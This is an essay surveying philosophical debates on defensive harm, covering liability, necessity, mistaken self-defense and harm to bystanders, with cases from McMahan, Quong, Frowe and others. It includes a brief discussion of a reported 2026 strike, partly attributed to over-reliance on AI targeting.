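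Internalism awkwardly implies that Gunman might be entitled to kill Victim in self-defense. McMahan replies that Gunman is more responsible for the fact that someone must now be harmed, so it would be disproportionate for him to kill Victim. In a parallel case, where the victim could simply retreat and call the police, McMahan thinks a third party may knock the gun away, injuring her hand. If the only way to stop her is to kill her, the third party must let her kill the attacker. McMahan accepts that she would then owe compensation, but only for a small part of the harm.

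The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Victim's own choice makes harm unavoidable. Gunman is more to blame overall, but it doesn't follow that he is more responsible for the threat Victim poses to him. An internalist could instead hold that Gunman keeps his right not to suffer unnecessary harm but has lost the right to enforce it by harming Victim. This gives the intuitive verdict, although it leaves Gunman with a right he can do little to enforce.

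Externalists think liability depends on what the attacker has done and not on the defender's other options. On this view, Victim acts wrongly if he shoots Gunman, but he doesn't wrong Gunman. Helen Frowe's version still requires that harming the attacker be a means of averting the threat. If a poisoner has already given Victim a fatal dose, and there is no antidote, the poisoner isn't liable to defensive force, because force couldn't save Victim. Gunman is liable because shooting him would avert the threat.

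Externalism is least convincing when the attacker is making an honest mistake. If Victim could step aside but kills the attacker anyway, the attacker seems to have a complaint of her own, and externalists can say only that her death was wrong in some impersonal way. McMahan thinks they also cannot explain why a third party may injure the victim's hand to save an attacker who has no right against being shot. An externalist could answer with Bowen and Goodrich's proposal that acting impermissibly is enough for liability, even when the act wrongs nobody.

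Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong take a third position, that an attacker loses his ordinary right against defensive harm but keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others can avoid inflicting without much sacrifice. This right rests on urgent need, so even a murderer cannot forfeit it. Victim would violate it by shooting Gunman instead of jumping, unless sparing him required a serious sacrifice.

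Quong later explained necessity through the duty to rescue. He argues that a murderer has a right that prison guards save him from a fire if they can do so without too great a burden on themselves, and that a victim must likewise save her attacker from her own bullet. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, replies that refraining from killing someone isn't rescuing him. She also finds it incoherent that an attacker could forfeit his right not to be killed by his victim and then regain it as a right to be rescued. Firth and Quong's earlier account includes a separate right not to suffer avoidable harm, but Fabre thinks this assumes the disputed claim that attackers do not forfeit that right.

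In *Rescue and necessity*, Joseph and Pummer (2023) argue that an attacker's right against unnecessary force must be stronger than a right to be rescued. Suppose a defender blows off all four of an attacker's limbs when one would have been enough. On Quong's account, her fault is failing to rescue the other three. But people may usually leave one stranger to lose three limbs in order to save another from the same loss, whereas the defender doesn't seem to be allowed to blow off three extra limbs for that purpose. This is a serious problem for the rescue account, though not for the underlying idea that attackers keep some protection.

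### Which rescues must a defender compare?

A defender must compare more than the different ways of saving a particular victim from a particular threat, although philosophers have usually assumed that this comparison is enough. This is true even when there is only one victim. Suppose two equally culpable attackers independently try to kill a woman, and she can scare off both by doing 10 units of harm to the first or 20 to the second. Force against each would be necessary if he were the only attacker, but she may harm only the first.

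Kieran Oberman goes further in *Killing and Rescuing*, arguing that an opportunity to save somebody else can make killing unnecessary. Yuki Iwaki's account of a University of Edinburgh seminar on the paper gives his main example. You can save Victim only by killing Attacker. A snake has bitten Hiker, and you can save her only by driving her to the hospital immediately. You have time to save only one of them, and both are strangers to you. On the usual view, killing Attacker is necessary because nothing else will save Victim. Oberman thinks saving a life is the end important enough to kill for, and you can achieve that without killing anyone by driving Hiker to the hospital.

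The scoring method supports his view if it covers both rescues. If you drive Hiker, Victim dies, for a score of 100. If you kill Attacker, Hiker and Attacker both die, for a score of 100 plus Attacker's discounted death. Killing Attacker is therefore worse at any discount factor above zero. If Attacker were about to kill two people, driving Hiker would score 200, and killing Attacker would be better at any discount factor below one.

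One could reply that murder is worse than death by snakebite, so stopping it is a different and more important end. Oberman allows that it may be more important, but doubts that the difference is large enough to justify killing. Parry similarly thinks that reasons to prevent injustice are real but too weak to justify killing.

Under the wider view, a rescuer may still favor her own daughter over Hiker, ignore alternatives that are too burdensome for her, and carry out duties she has taken on as a police officer or soldier. If she will in fact save both people, killing Attacker is necessary. The view restricts impartial strangers more than victims, who may generally favor themselves. It would still have large effects in practice, because military intervention often costs far more per life saved than anti-poverty programs, which Oberman estimates can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000.

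In *Why We (Usually) Shouldn't Fund Rebellions*, Frowe reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which two trolleys are each heading for a different group of five people. You can turn the first onto a track where it will kill Workman, who is innocent, or the second onto an empty track, but you have time to turn only one. It seems clear that you must turn the second, and that you would wrong Workman by killing him.

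Frowe applies this to states that fund foreign rebels. *Liability for Wrongful Assistance* (2022) notes that governments often present such funding as a safe middle course between doing nothing and risking their own troops. But rebellions almost always harm innocent people. If a state could save more lives for the same money by preventing disease, without causing comparable harm, Frowe thinks that funding the rebels instead wrongs the people they will harm, even if the rebels themselves have no better option and are justified in fighting. For this reason, she thinks funding rebels is nearly always impermissible.

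A reader who commented on her article objected that resisting aggression has value in itself. Suppose you can either save ten victims by stunning their ten would-be murderers and a bystander, or save ten drowning people by throwing them a life buoy. The reader doubted that you must throw the buoy. That is plausible if the bystander will only be stunned, but much less so if she will die. Frowe's case is also easier to accept than Oberman's because Workman has his full right not to be killed, whereas Attacker has made himself liable. Someone could agree with Frowe about Workman and still think that a murderer should not escape defensive force just because a snake bit someone else.

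### Defenders who gave up a gentler option

Sometimes a defender has only a lethal option left because of something he did earlier. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case Damage, Villain is trying to kill Victim, who has a gun and a Taser. The Taser would stop Villain without killing him, but Victim destroys it and can then survive only by shooting Villain dead. It is hard to believe that the shooting satisfies the necessity condition. The same seems true if Victim knew that Villain would probably attack him that day and deliberately left the Taser at home.

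Schwartz (2020) argues in *Necessity Historically Considered* that the necessity requirement applies once the defender has solid grounds to expect an attack, which may be well before it begins. A defender who fails to acquire or keep the least harmful effective option may therefore violate the requirement whatever he does later. This view differs from treating imminence merely as a sign that no gentler option remains.

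Schwartz distinguishes excessive harm, which is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, from wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable. Excessive harm is generally less bad, so even though Victim has breached necessity, he may have a lesser-evil justification for killing Villain rather than letting Villain kill him.

Jonas Haeg rejects this solution in *Necessity Over Time* (2025). According to the encyclopedia, he sees no more reason for third parties to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. He also points out that Victim could permissibly kill several villains in Damage, although several deaths would not be a lesser evil than one.

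Haeg instead distinguishes ahistorical necessity, which considers only the options available at the time of the attack, from historical necessity, which also considers how earlier choices limited those options. Force against a culpable attacker has to meet only the ahistorical standard, so Victim may shoot Villain, but force against a non-culpable attacker has to meet the historical one. If someone had drugged Villain and sent him after Victim in a delirium, the destroyed Taser would count against shooting him. It would not necessarily rule out shooting, because Haeg holds that failing the historical standard only makes force harder to justify.

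This is partly right, since a murderer has little standing to complain about what his victim left at home. But it also implies that if Victim destroyed the Taser during the attack because he would rather kill Villain than stun him, shooting Villain would still satisfy necessity. Haeg could answer that destroying the Taser was wrong even though the later shot was not. Defenders who provoke an attack to gain an excuse for force raise a related problem.

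It also matters who limited the options. If a passer-by with only a gun arrives after Victim has destroyed his Taser, she has not given up a gentler option herself, so even the historical standard gives little reason to stop her from shooting. A third party can also take away the defender's gentler option, a problem for which the encyclopedia cites Patrick Tomlin's *Making Harm Necessary* (2026). If a thief steals the Taser, Victim has done nothing to make killing necessary, and the thief plausibly shares responsibility for Villain's death.

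### Must a defender acquire gentler means?

If necessity can require a defender to bring a Taser, it can presumably require her to buy one. Potential victims could then have to arrange their lives around the people who threaten them. Fabre discusses Quong's case Dangerous Party, in which Betty has reliable information that Albert will assault her if she goes to a party. She could stay home, but she goes, and has to kill him to survive. Quong thinks she does not violate necessity. Otherwise, victims of domestic abuse would wrong their abusers by defending themselves after failing to avoid provoking them.

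Yet Quong also thinks that if Albert attacks Betty at the party and she can safely leave, she must leave instead of killing him. Fabre asks why she need not also stay home, since that may burden her no more than leaving. Quong answers that Albert cannot demand that Betty stay home, because only his own unjustified choice makes her presence dangerous. Fabre replies that this is equally true once they are both at the party. Quong points out that when Betty decides whether to go, Albert is not yet threatening her. He has given her no grounds for using force, so he cannot cite them to ask her to use less. This reply helps more when the danger is still vague than when Betty has been told exactly what Albert will do.

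Unlike staying home, carrying a Taser leaves Betty free to go wherever she likes. Even so, the requirement to carry one must weaken as the burden on her grows. The earlier scores give a rough idea of how large a burden she could be required to accept. Suppose a Taser works as well as a gun but does the attacker only 5 units of harm instead of 100. If harm to the attacker is weighted by 0.1, having the Taser saves 9.5 weighted units if the attack happens. If the chance of an attack is one in two, the expected saving is 4.75 units, so Betty should accept a burden nearly as bad as a broken arm. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected saving is less than a hundredth of a unit, and she has to do almost nothing.

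Many people will think that a burden nearly as bad as a broken arm is too much to bear for the sake of a likely murderer. Firth and Quong's humanitarian right would not require it, because that right covers only harm that others can avoid with little burden to themselves. Police officers have a stronger reason to acquire gentler means of defense, because they can expect many violent encounters and cannot know in advance who will attack them. Some attackers will be delirious or mistaken, and even on Haeg's view, an officer would find it harder to justify shooting such an attacker if she had left her Taser at the station.

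## What if the defender is mistaken?

In most of the cases so far, we are told who the attacker is and what he will do. Real defenders have to guess, and some shoot innocent people. In McMahan's case Mistake, Homeowner hears on the news that a dangerous murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, has car trouble near her house and rings the bell to ask for a phone. She takes him for his brother and aims her shotgun at him.

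Whether she may fire depends on which of Derek Parfit's three senses of "permissible" we mean. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it would be permissible in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible if what the agent's evidence gives her decisive reason to believe were true. It is permissible in the belief-relative sense if it would be permissible if her actual beliefs were true, however foolish they are. Shooting the twin is wrong in the fact-relative sense, since he has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. It is permissible in the other two senses if her evidence is as good as the case stipulates. If she had panicked and shot a stranger who looked nothing like the murderer, her act would be permissible only in the belief-relative sense, which is a weak defense.

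Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, doubts that the resident has good enough evidence even in the usual version of the case. In one telling, the authorities have warned that the killer attacks anyone he meets, and the resident opens the door and lunges at the twin with a knife. Someone who had heard that warning would normally keep the door locked, and a resemblance to a man she has never met is a weak reason to stab a visitor who has shown no weapon. Readers who think she loses her rights may partly be reacting to her rashness. The philosophical question is what follows if she has been careful.

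### Losing rights by following the evidence

McMahan thinks that Homeowner makes herself liable to be killed, for the same reason as Conscientious Driver. She is not to blame, but she took a moral risk with someone else's life, so she, rather than the twin, should bear the harm when it turns out badly.

Ferzan objects that Homeowner also gambles if she doesn't shoot, because she then risks her own life. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers that risking one's own life is morally different from shifting the risk onto someone who may be innocent. That answer is fair when she acts for her own sake, but it works less well in a variation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the escaped prisoner is a notorious child-killer and Homeowner's child is in the house. Her evidence then indicates that she is required to shoot. People usually have to bear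 the consequences of their gambles because they could have declined them, and it seems unfair for her to lose her rights by doing what she has every reason to think is her duty.

Bazargan answers the unfairness complaint with an analogy. A badly injured walker breaks into an empty cabin, uses the medical supplies and calls for help. He acts permissibly, yet he owes the owner for the window and the bandages. So a person can do everything morality asks and still have to bear a burden that would otherwise fall on someone else. One might object that owing compensation is different from being open to force, since the owner could not permissibly have kept the walker out. Bazargan agrees about the owner, but points out that the walker's break-in, unlike Homeowner's shot, was permissible given all the facts. Stopping Homeowner therefore does not prevent anything she has a fact-relative permission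 to do.

This shows that acting on good evidence does not excuse people from every burden. But a gunshot wound is much worse than a broken window, and Bazargan's argument for extending the point to such serious harms is shaky. He imagines someone who has injured both himself and a stranger and must pay for the stranger's surgery, even though he then cannot afford his own. But this person acted negligently, which many people would count as a kind of fault.

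Bazargan also thinks the usual responsibility account is too harsh on people who are only slightly responsible. He holds that people are liable to harm only in proportion to their responsibility. Suppose death counts as 100 units of harm and Homeowner is 40 percent responsible for the threat to the twin. She is then liable to at most 40 units, and killing her would infringe her right not to suffer the other 60. Bazargan argues that killing her can still be justified as the lesser evil, since the alternative is to let her kill someone who is not liable to any harm.

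A lesser-evil justification normally needs a wide margin, and 100 against 60 is not very wide, which is a difficulty for Bazargan's account. The difficulty is greater in Conscientious Driver. Bazargan considers Driver less responsible than Homeowner, because Homeowner means to kill someone and Driver does not. If Driver is 5 percent responsible, the comparison is 100 against 95. Either the required margin is much smaller here than in Trolley, or Pedestrian is not permitted to kill Driver.

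### Quong's alternative

Quong agrees that Homeowner is liable but rejects the explanation in terms of fairness and gambles. On his moral status account, a person becomes liable when her act is evidence-relatively permissible only on the assumption that someone lacks a right that he in fact has. Homeowner's shot would be permissible only if the man at the door had lost his right not to be killed, and he hasn't. She therefore treats him as having fewer rights than other people. Driver does not treat anyone this way, because the benefits of careful driving justify its small risks even to pedestrians whose rights are intact.

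The account gives the verdicts most people want in these two cases, but it has an odd implication when the evidence changes. Christie reports that Quong considers a version in which the resident has misleading evidence that the man at the door has been drugged and is not responsible for what he does. Quong concedes that the resident would not be liable, because she would then be justified by her prerogative to favor her own life, which does not assume that the man has lost any rights. So whether a stranger may shoot Homeowner to save the twin could depend on what the newsreader said about his brother's state of mind, even though the twin is equally innocent and in equal danger either way.

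Clark's *"As If": Reasonable Mistakes and Defensive Liability* (2026) gives a longer list of objections. According to the encyclopedia's summary, Clark first objects that mistakes about whether an action endangers anyone can also make a person liable. For example, a demolition crew that reasonably but wrongly thinks a building is empty has made no assumption about anybody's rights. Quong's account also exempts people who wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification, since that justification accepts that the person harmed has a right. Clark adds that the best reading of treating someone "as if" he lacked rights supports Thomson's causal account, which Quong rejects.

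Christie illustrates the second objection with a case. Five people appear to be trapped in front of a trolley but are in no danger. Betty is trapped on the side-track. Albert, who hates her, ignores the five and turns the trolley to kill her. His evidence happened to support turning it, and that support did not depend on Betty's lacking rights, so Quong's account implies that Albert is not liable, which can't be right. Quong could make culpability a second basis for liability, but he has argued at length against giving it that role.

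Other critics question Quong's reason for exempting Driver. He thinks we have rights only against conduct we can reasonably demand that others avoid, and that it would be unreasonable to demand that careful people never drive. But it seems at least as unreasonable to demand that Homeowner let an apparent murderer kill her. By that test, the twin may never have had a right not to be shot.

### Whom should a stranger help?

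Suppose that killing Homeowner is the only way to save the twin, and that a stranger across the road knows who he is. The main accounts give these answers:

| Account | Is Homeowner liable? | May the twin kill her? | May the stranger kill her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (McMahan) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moral status (Quong) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional responsibility (Bazargan) | Only to less than death | Yes, as the lesser evil | Yes, as the lesser evil |
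| Culpability (Ferzan) | No | Only if he has a prerogative | No |

Almost everyone wants to let the twin fight back, and a prerogative would be enough to permit that. The case for Homeowner's liability therefore depends heavily on the last column. Quong supports it with an example in which soldiers are tricked into attacking civilians they take for terrorists. He finds it obvious that peacekeepers who know the truth should stop the soldiers, even if they must kill more soldiers than they save civilians. Christie answers that people may simply think it is worse for civilians to die than soldiers, and that peacekeepers have a special duty to protect civilians. Christie doubts that, without those features, intuitions about third parties are as clear as intuitions about self-defense. This seems right, though the culpability account still implies that a stranger should not intervene to save a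 man who has only rung a doorbell.

Strangers often know no more than the defender. A neighbor who has heard the same broadcast will mistake the innocent twin on the doorstep for the murderer and think the woman is protecting herself, so helping her will be permissible relative to his evidence. If the twin grabs a weapon to save himself, he will look guiltier. Two careful people may then shoot at an innocent man, and on McMahan's account both are liable to defensive force.

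A stranger may also know about the danger but not whether the person causing it is liable. In one of Quong's cases, Albert is about to press a button on his phone that will set off a bomb, and only someone with an advanced degree in electronics could see that the phone might have been tampered with. Christie adds a bystander who knows about the bomb but has never met Albert. The bystander cannot know whether Albert has such a degree, so she cannot tell whether he could have foreseen the danger, which on Quong's account determines whether he is responsible for it.

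### People who make themselves look dangerous

Unlike the twin, pranksters and bluffers cause the defender's mistake, so it seems fair that they should bear more of the resulting harm. Ferzan builds this idea into her account of self-defense. She requires that the person harmed really be culpable, but judges necessity and proportionality by what the defender believes. In her example, a woman loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. Ferzan thinks he was justified, because the woman had no right to make him guess. By contrast, a man who kills an actor holding a stage gun has at most an excuse, because the actor is not culpable.

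McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, changes the first case so that a villain has convinced the woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment with a blank cartridge. She is innocent, but everything looks the same to the man. The law has to give people guidance they can follow, and he could not follow a rule to shoot in one case and not in the other.

McMahan also asks what else a culpable attempt would justify. In his example, a man has secretly replaced the bullets in his enemy's gun with blanks. While she fires at him, a sniper unconnected to her takes aim from a basement window, and the man can save himself only by shooting his enemy so that her body blocks the window. If attempting murder is enough to make her liable, he may apparently kill her to stop someone else's attack. McMahan reports that intuitions about this are divided.

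Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, separates a right from the things that usually come with it. On this view, someone who culpably points a fake gun at a stranger keeps her right not to be harmed but loses the standing to complain, to claim compensation, to fight back and to receive defensive help from others. This explains why it seems wrong to shoot a bluffer when you know the gun is a toy, and why her family could hardly sue a defender who didn't know. The loss of defensive help is the hardest part to accept. A passer-by who recognizes the toy can presumably still shout that it is fake, since shouting harms no one, but it is less obvious that he is forbidden to knock the defender's arm aside.

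Culpability matters here, but the defender often cannot detect it. Christie imagines an evil twin who knows about the escape and the warning and rings the bell to frighten the resident, who, from inside the house, cannot tell him apart from the innocent twin.

### Which mistakes are reasonable?

Philosophers often call a mistake reasonable when the evidence supported it. Ripstein (2012) argues in *Mistakes* that reasonableness in self-defense depends on more than whether a belief is plausible. A defender's false belief harms somebody else, so a standard for defenders also has to be fair to the people they might shoot.

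Renée Jørgensen, who has also published as Renée Jørgensen Bolinger, gives the most detailed account of mistaken defense in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2021). She argues that everyone is entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of suffering unjust harm, and that a social convention about signals helps settle what is fair. Drawing a gun on someone is a plausible example, because people can easily avoid doing it and defenders can rely on it when they have no time to investigate. On her view, a defender who follows a fair convention but is mistaken does not violate the rights of the person she harms. This view is more forgiving than McMahan's or Quong's, but it may not help Homeowner, because ringing a doorbell does not signal an attack.

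The approach also explains what is wrong with treating a person's race as evidence of danger. Some people argue that mistakes about members of a group are more excusable if the group commits more crimes on average. Jørgensen gives four replies in *Demographic Statistics in Defensive Decisions* (2021). Each person belongs to many groups with different crime rates, and it is usually unclear which rate applies to him. Even a well-chosen rate rarely makes it at all likely that a particular person is attacking. Relying on such statistics places new burdens on the group, and these probably cancel any justification the statistics provide. Finally, facts about a person's demographic group are the wrong kind of fact to weaken his rights.

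To illustrate the second reply, suppose that one in 10,000 strangers from one group is about to attack, and two in 10,000 from another. A stranger from the second group is twice as likely to be an attacker, but 9,998 out of 10,000 are harmless, and a rule that made it easier to shoot them would protect very few defenders. The fourth reply matters most because the others depend on the statistics being weak.

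Bias can also affect what a defender thinks she sees. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues tested this with a video game. Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or wallet, and players had to press one button to shoot armed men and another to spare unarmed ones. In the first experiment, players had 850 milliseconds to respond, and they were quicker to shoot armed men who were black and to spare unarmed men who were white. When a second experiment cut the limit to 630 milliseconds, the bias appeared in players' errors. In later experiments, the size of the bias varied with players' awareness of the cultural stereotype but not with their personal prejudice, and black and white players showed similar levels of it.

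Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015) combined 42 such studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* Participants were reliably but only slightly faster to shoot armed black targets than armed white ones (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slower to spare unarmed black targets than unarmed white ones (by 0.11). They also had a lower threshold for shooting black targets, by 0.19 standard deviations, though this estimate was imprecise. There was no reliable overall difference in how often they shot unarmed targets, but in studies from American states with permissive gun laws, they shot unarmed black targets more often than unarmed white ones.

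Pressing buttons in a laboratory is a poor model of a real shooting, and the meta-analysis does not support large claims about mistaken killings. Still, the finding about prejudice suggests that a defender cannot rule out bias by being sure of her own good will. If she mistakes a wallet for a gun because of the holder's race, her belief is sincere but much less clearly reasonable.

### Finding out before using force

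If the permission to use force depended only on the evidence a defender already has, she could make more force permissible by refusing to look for more evidence. Basing permission on her evidence is therefore plausible only if she also has some duty to investigate. This duty can come from the necessity requirement, because asking a question is often a less harmful way to deal with a possible threat than shooting.

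How much a defender must do to check for a mistake depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the man at the door is the murderer, and that Homeowner could call out and ask who he is. If he is innocent, asking would reveal this half the time, so it would cut the chance that she kills an innocent man from 10 percent to 5. It would also add two percentage points to her own risk of death. Even if she may give her own life twice the weight of a stranger's, those two points count as four, which is less than the five-point reduction in risk to an innocent visitor, so she should ask. If asking added ten points to her risk, she could shoot at once. A locked door makes asking much safer, which is one reason opening it looks careless.

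Bazargan credits David Rodin with a more general reason for caution. Defenders usually have a stake in the outcome and must act fast with incomplete information, whereas a court can establish afterwards who was responsible. This is a reason to compensate victims later rather than use force now where possible, but not when the victim would die, since nobody can compensate her for that.

Armed forces can investigate many targets long before they attack, so haste is less of an excuse for their mistakes. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released official findings by November 26. Palantir, whose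 AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. This pace suggests that a final human check may have been brief, but many people can work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

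The reported causes would also have different moral implications. If the intelligence was out of date and nobody had any sign of this, the officers who approved the strike may have acted permissibly relative to their evidence, and whoever should have kept the records current would be mainly at fault. If officers ignored warnings, the strike was probably unjustified even in the evidence-relative sense, because the warnings were part of the evidence. If they trusted a system's output without knowing how often it was wrong or how old its data was, they had less evidence than they thought.

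## When may bystanders be harmed in defending victims?

Defensive force often hurts people who have nothing to do with the attack, as when a bullet passes through its target or a bomb throws debris across a border. Harming these bystanders requires a lesser-evil justification, which means the good must far exceed the harm. Even then, someone usually owes them compensation.

### How much good is enough?

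In one case in McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense*, two culpable attackers are about to kill a woman. She can kill them both, which gives her a 99 percent chance of survival but leaves her with a minor injury. Or she can do something that kills a bystander but is certain to stop the attackers, with no harm to them or to her. Killing the bystander protects her better and causes one death instead of two, yet she clearly must kill the attackers instead. The bystander's death would be about as bad as her own, so it can't be the lesser evil. A stranger defending her would have even less excuse for killing the bystander, since he can't appeal to a prerogative to favor his own life.

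McMahan treats trivial harm to a bystander differently. He thinks the woman should give a bystander a painful bruise if that would let her avoid killing a murderer.

McMahan also thinks that killing two bystanders can be proportionate when it saves a hundred people, but a defender must still look for a better option. Suppose ten culpable attackers are about to kill a hundred people. Killing all ten would have a 99 percent chance of saving everyone. Killing one would certainly save everyone but would also kill two bystanders. He says the defender should kill the ten. The earlier scoring method gives the same answer if killing a bystander counts five times as heavily as failing to save someone. The 1 percent risk to the hundred then counts as one expected death and the two bystanders count as ten, so killing the nine extra attackers is better at any discount factor below one.

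Writers rarely commit themselves to a threshold, and five is just the number in the usual version of Trolley. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan (2014) returns to the raid near a neutral border, now carried out by a bomber crew. The raid will save 100 civilians and kill all five inhabitants of a village across the border. That ratio of twenty to one is much better than the ratio in Trolley, but Engineer redirects an existing threat, while the bombers create a new one. Kamm (2024) asks whether it might be permissible to redirect a missile from a large city toward a small town even if one may not kill people in some other way to stop it. If redirection is easier to justify, we can infer little about bombing from the five-to-one ratio in Trolley. McMahan suspects that the difference between redirecting a threat and creating one is too small to outweigh the bombers' better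 ratio.

Writers also disagree about what counts as the good a rescuer achieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that a rescuer may cause more harm to innocent people when saving victims from an arsonist's fire than from one started by lightning, because in the arson case she also prevents a wrong. Anyone persuaded by Parry's argument that preventing injustice adds little to the good achieved will set the same limit on harm to bystanders for both fires.

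### Does it matter how the harm comes about?

Many philosophers think the threshold depends on how the defender harms the bystander. The most familiar distinction is between doing harm and allowing it. In a pair of cases from Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people may drive past one person who also needs rescue, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road.

If you can stop a murderer only with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders, you may not use it. But McMahan describes a case in which you can kill the murderer without hurting anyone else, and he is the only surgeon who can save two patients tomorrow. Killing him seems permissible, although two innocent people will die as a result. McMahan concludes that preventing people from being saved counts for less than killing them.

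The encyclopedia gives two cases, based on Kaila Draper's, that compare doing harm with enabling others to do it. In one, a villain will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In the other, his gun is in a safe, and he will kill you unless you give him the code. If you do, he will shoot the innocent person himself. Giving him the code seems easier to justify, though some philosophers doubt that the difference between doing and enabling harm matters.

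The distinction between intended and foreseen harm is more controversial. The standard example contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to demoralize the enemy, with a tactical bomber, who destroys a military target knowing that the blast will kill as many civilians nearby. Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, denies that intention matters here. He imagines one man who is paid to smash a fly on a stranger's forehead, knowing that this will crush her skull, and another who is paid to crush her skull, knowing that this will kill the fly. He considers both men murderers. He then supposes that the fly carries a virus that would exterminate humanity, and finds it hard to believe that saving a given number of lives could justify killing the stranger as a side effect of killing the fly but not as a means of killing it.

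These cases are less decisive than Steinhoff thinks. Both killings are obviously wrong when the benefit is a payment, and both may be justified when it is the survival of humanity. The distinction between direct attacks and side effects is supposed to matter between these extremes, when a defender can save five people or fifty. Howard Nye's *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) offers a better reason to doubt the distinction. Direct attacks and side effects often differ greatly in how likely they are to cause harm or do good, and Nye argues that they do not differ intrinsically once we set this aside.

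Using a person as a means raises the threshold most. In the case called Transplant, a surgeon could kill one healthy person to give her organs to five patients, and many people who would turn the trolley would not let the surgeon do this. The same contrast in defense is between firing a shot that also hits a bystander and seizing her as a shield. Walen reports that Victor Tadros treats using someone merely as a means as a multiplier on the significance of the harm, and would permit it to save a million people. Anyone who permits killing one person as a side effect of saving five, but requires that a million be saved before one person may be used as a means, needs a multiplier of 200,000. It is hard to see what could support that figure except a strong feeling about Transplant.

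### Who should compensate the bystander?

McMahan discusses a passer-by who finds a diabetic in a coma, breaks into an empty house and takes the insulin that saves him. McMahan thinks the diabetic should pay for the insulin if he can, because he will still be far better off than if nobody had helped, though ideally a public fund would spread the cost. The passer-by should not have to pay, because she has already given her time and making rescuers pay would discourage rescue.

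Steinhoff thinks that the passer-by owes the money because she infringed the owner's rights. McMahan suggested that nobody may owe it, since the owner would have had a duty to hand over the insulin if he had been at home. Steinhoff answers that a baker who has agreed to sell a cheesecake also has a duty to hand it over, and the customer still has to pay. If the passer-by is too poor to pay, perhaps nobody should insist on it, but she still owes the money and should at least apologize.

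When defending someone harms bystanders, the attacker is usually a better candidate to compensate them than the defender or the person she saved, because his wrongdoing made the harm necessary. If he is dead or cannot pay, it matters which of the other two should. The question is more complicated when the rescue also helps the people it injures. *Compensating beneficiaries* examines what anyone owes these people, using military rescue operations as its main example.

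### May the bystander fight back?

A claim to compensation does not always include a right to resist. In the encyclopedia's example, homeowners can claim compensation when a government demolishes their houses to build a road, but may not use force to stop it. However, a bystander may be about to lose her life, not just her property.

In Defensive Trolley, Engineer is about to turn the trolley toward Workman to save the five. Workman can stop her by throwing a grenade that will destroy the switch and kill her, and the trolley will then hit the five. Many people think he may throw it. Four philosophers give these answers:

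| | Is Engineer liable? | May Workman kill her? | May an unrelated stranger kill her to save Workman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhoff | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quong | No | Yes, at least if the five will still be saved | No |
| McMahan | No | No, but he may jam the switch if this doesn't harm her | No |
| Frowe | No | No, and he may not jam the switch either | No |

McMahan used to think the villagers could shoot down the bombers. He gave up this view in 2014, though he says his arguments are not decisive. He argues that if the bombers were liable, neutral strangers could kill them too, and so could the enemy soldiers whose own crimes made the raid necessary. He finds this last implication incredible.

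Steinhoff replies, much as Parry does, that liability alone is no reason to kill someone. An oak tree has no right against being cut down, but that does not justify cutting it down. The villagers have a reason to shoot, as do people with special ties to them, but neutral strangers do not. This answers the objection about strangers but is less comfortable when the people with special ties are enemy soldiers. Steinhoff accepts that such ties can sometimes justify even enemy soldiers in shooting.

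He also thinks McMahan's position is unstable. The villagers have done nothing to forfeit their right to life or their right to defend it, so he sees no reason why the bombers' justification should take away only the right of defense. McMahan himself gives a historical example that favors resistance. In the Winter War, the Soviet Union attacked Finland to secure territory it needed to defend Leningrad from the Nazis. Even supposing that the attack was the lesser evil, and that the Finns were entitled to refuse a land exchange, most people outside the Soviet Union admired the Finns for fighting.

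McMahan still allows bystanders to defend themselves in one way, by preventing the rescue that endangers them. Nearly everyone agrees that Workman need not turn the trolley onto himself to save the five. McMahan infers that Workman may also jam Engineer's switch, since this only prevents a rescue. He tentatively allows the five villagers to jam the plane's bomb doors even though the hundred civilians will then die, but he thinks there is a limit to how many people they may leave to die.

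Frowe rejects this inference. She argues that if Engineer is morally required to turn the trolley, Workman can't also be morally permitted to stop her. He may not kill her to save himself even once the five are safe, because she is not liable to be killed and her death would not be the lesser evil.

Despite these disputes, none of the four views in the table would permit an unrelated stranger to kill Engineer. Presumably the stranger should not jam the switch either, since she has no reason to prefer Workman to the five. Relatives are a harder case because Quong's prerogative extends to them, and McMahan leaves open that a parent might be permitted to defend a child who has no permission to defend himself.

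### Must a defender accept the lesser evil?

Frowe's view of Workman depends on her claim, defended in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), that the ordinary duty to rescue requires Engineer to turn the trolley.

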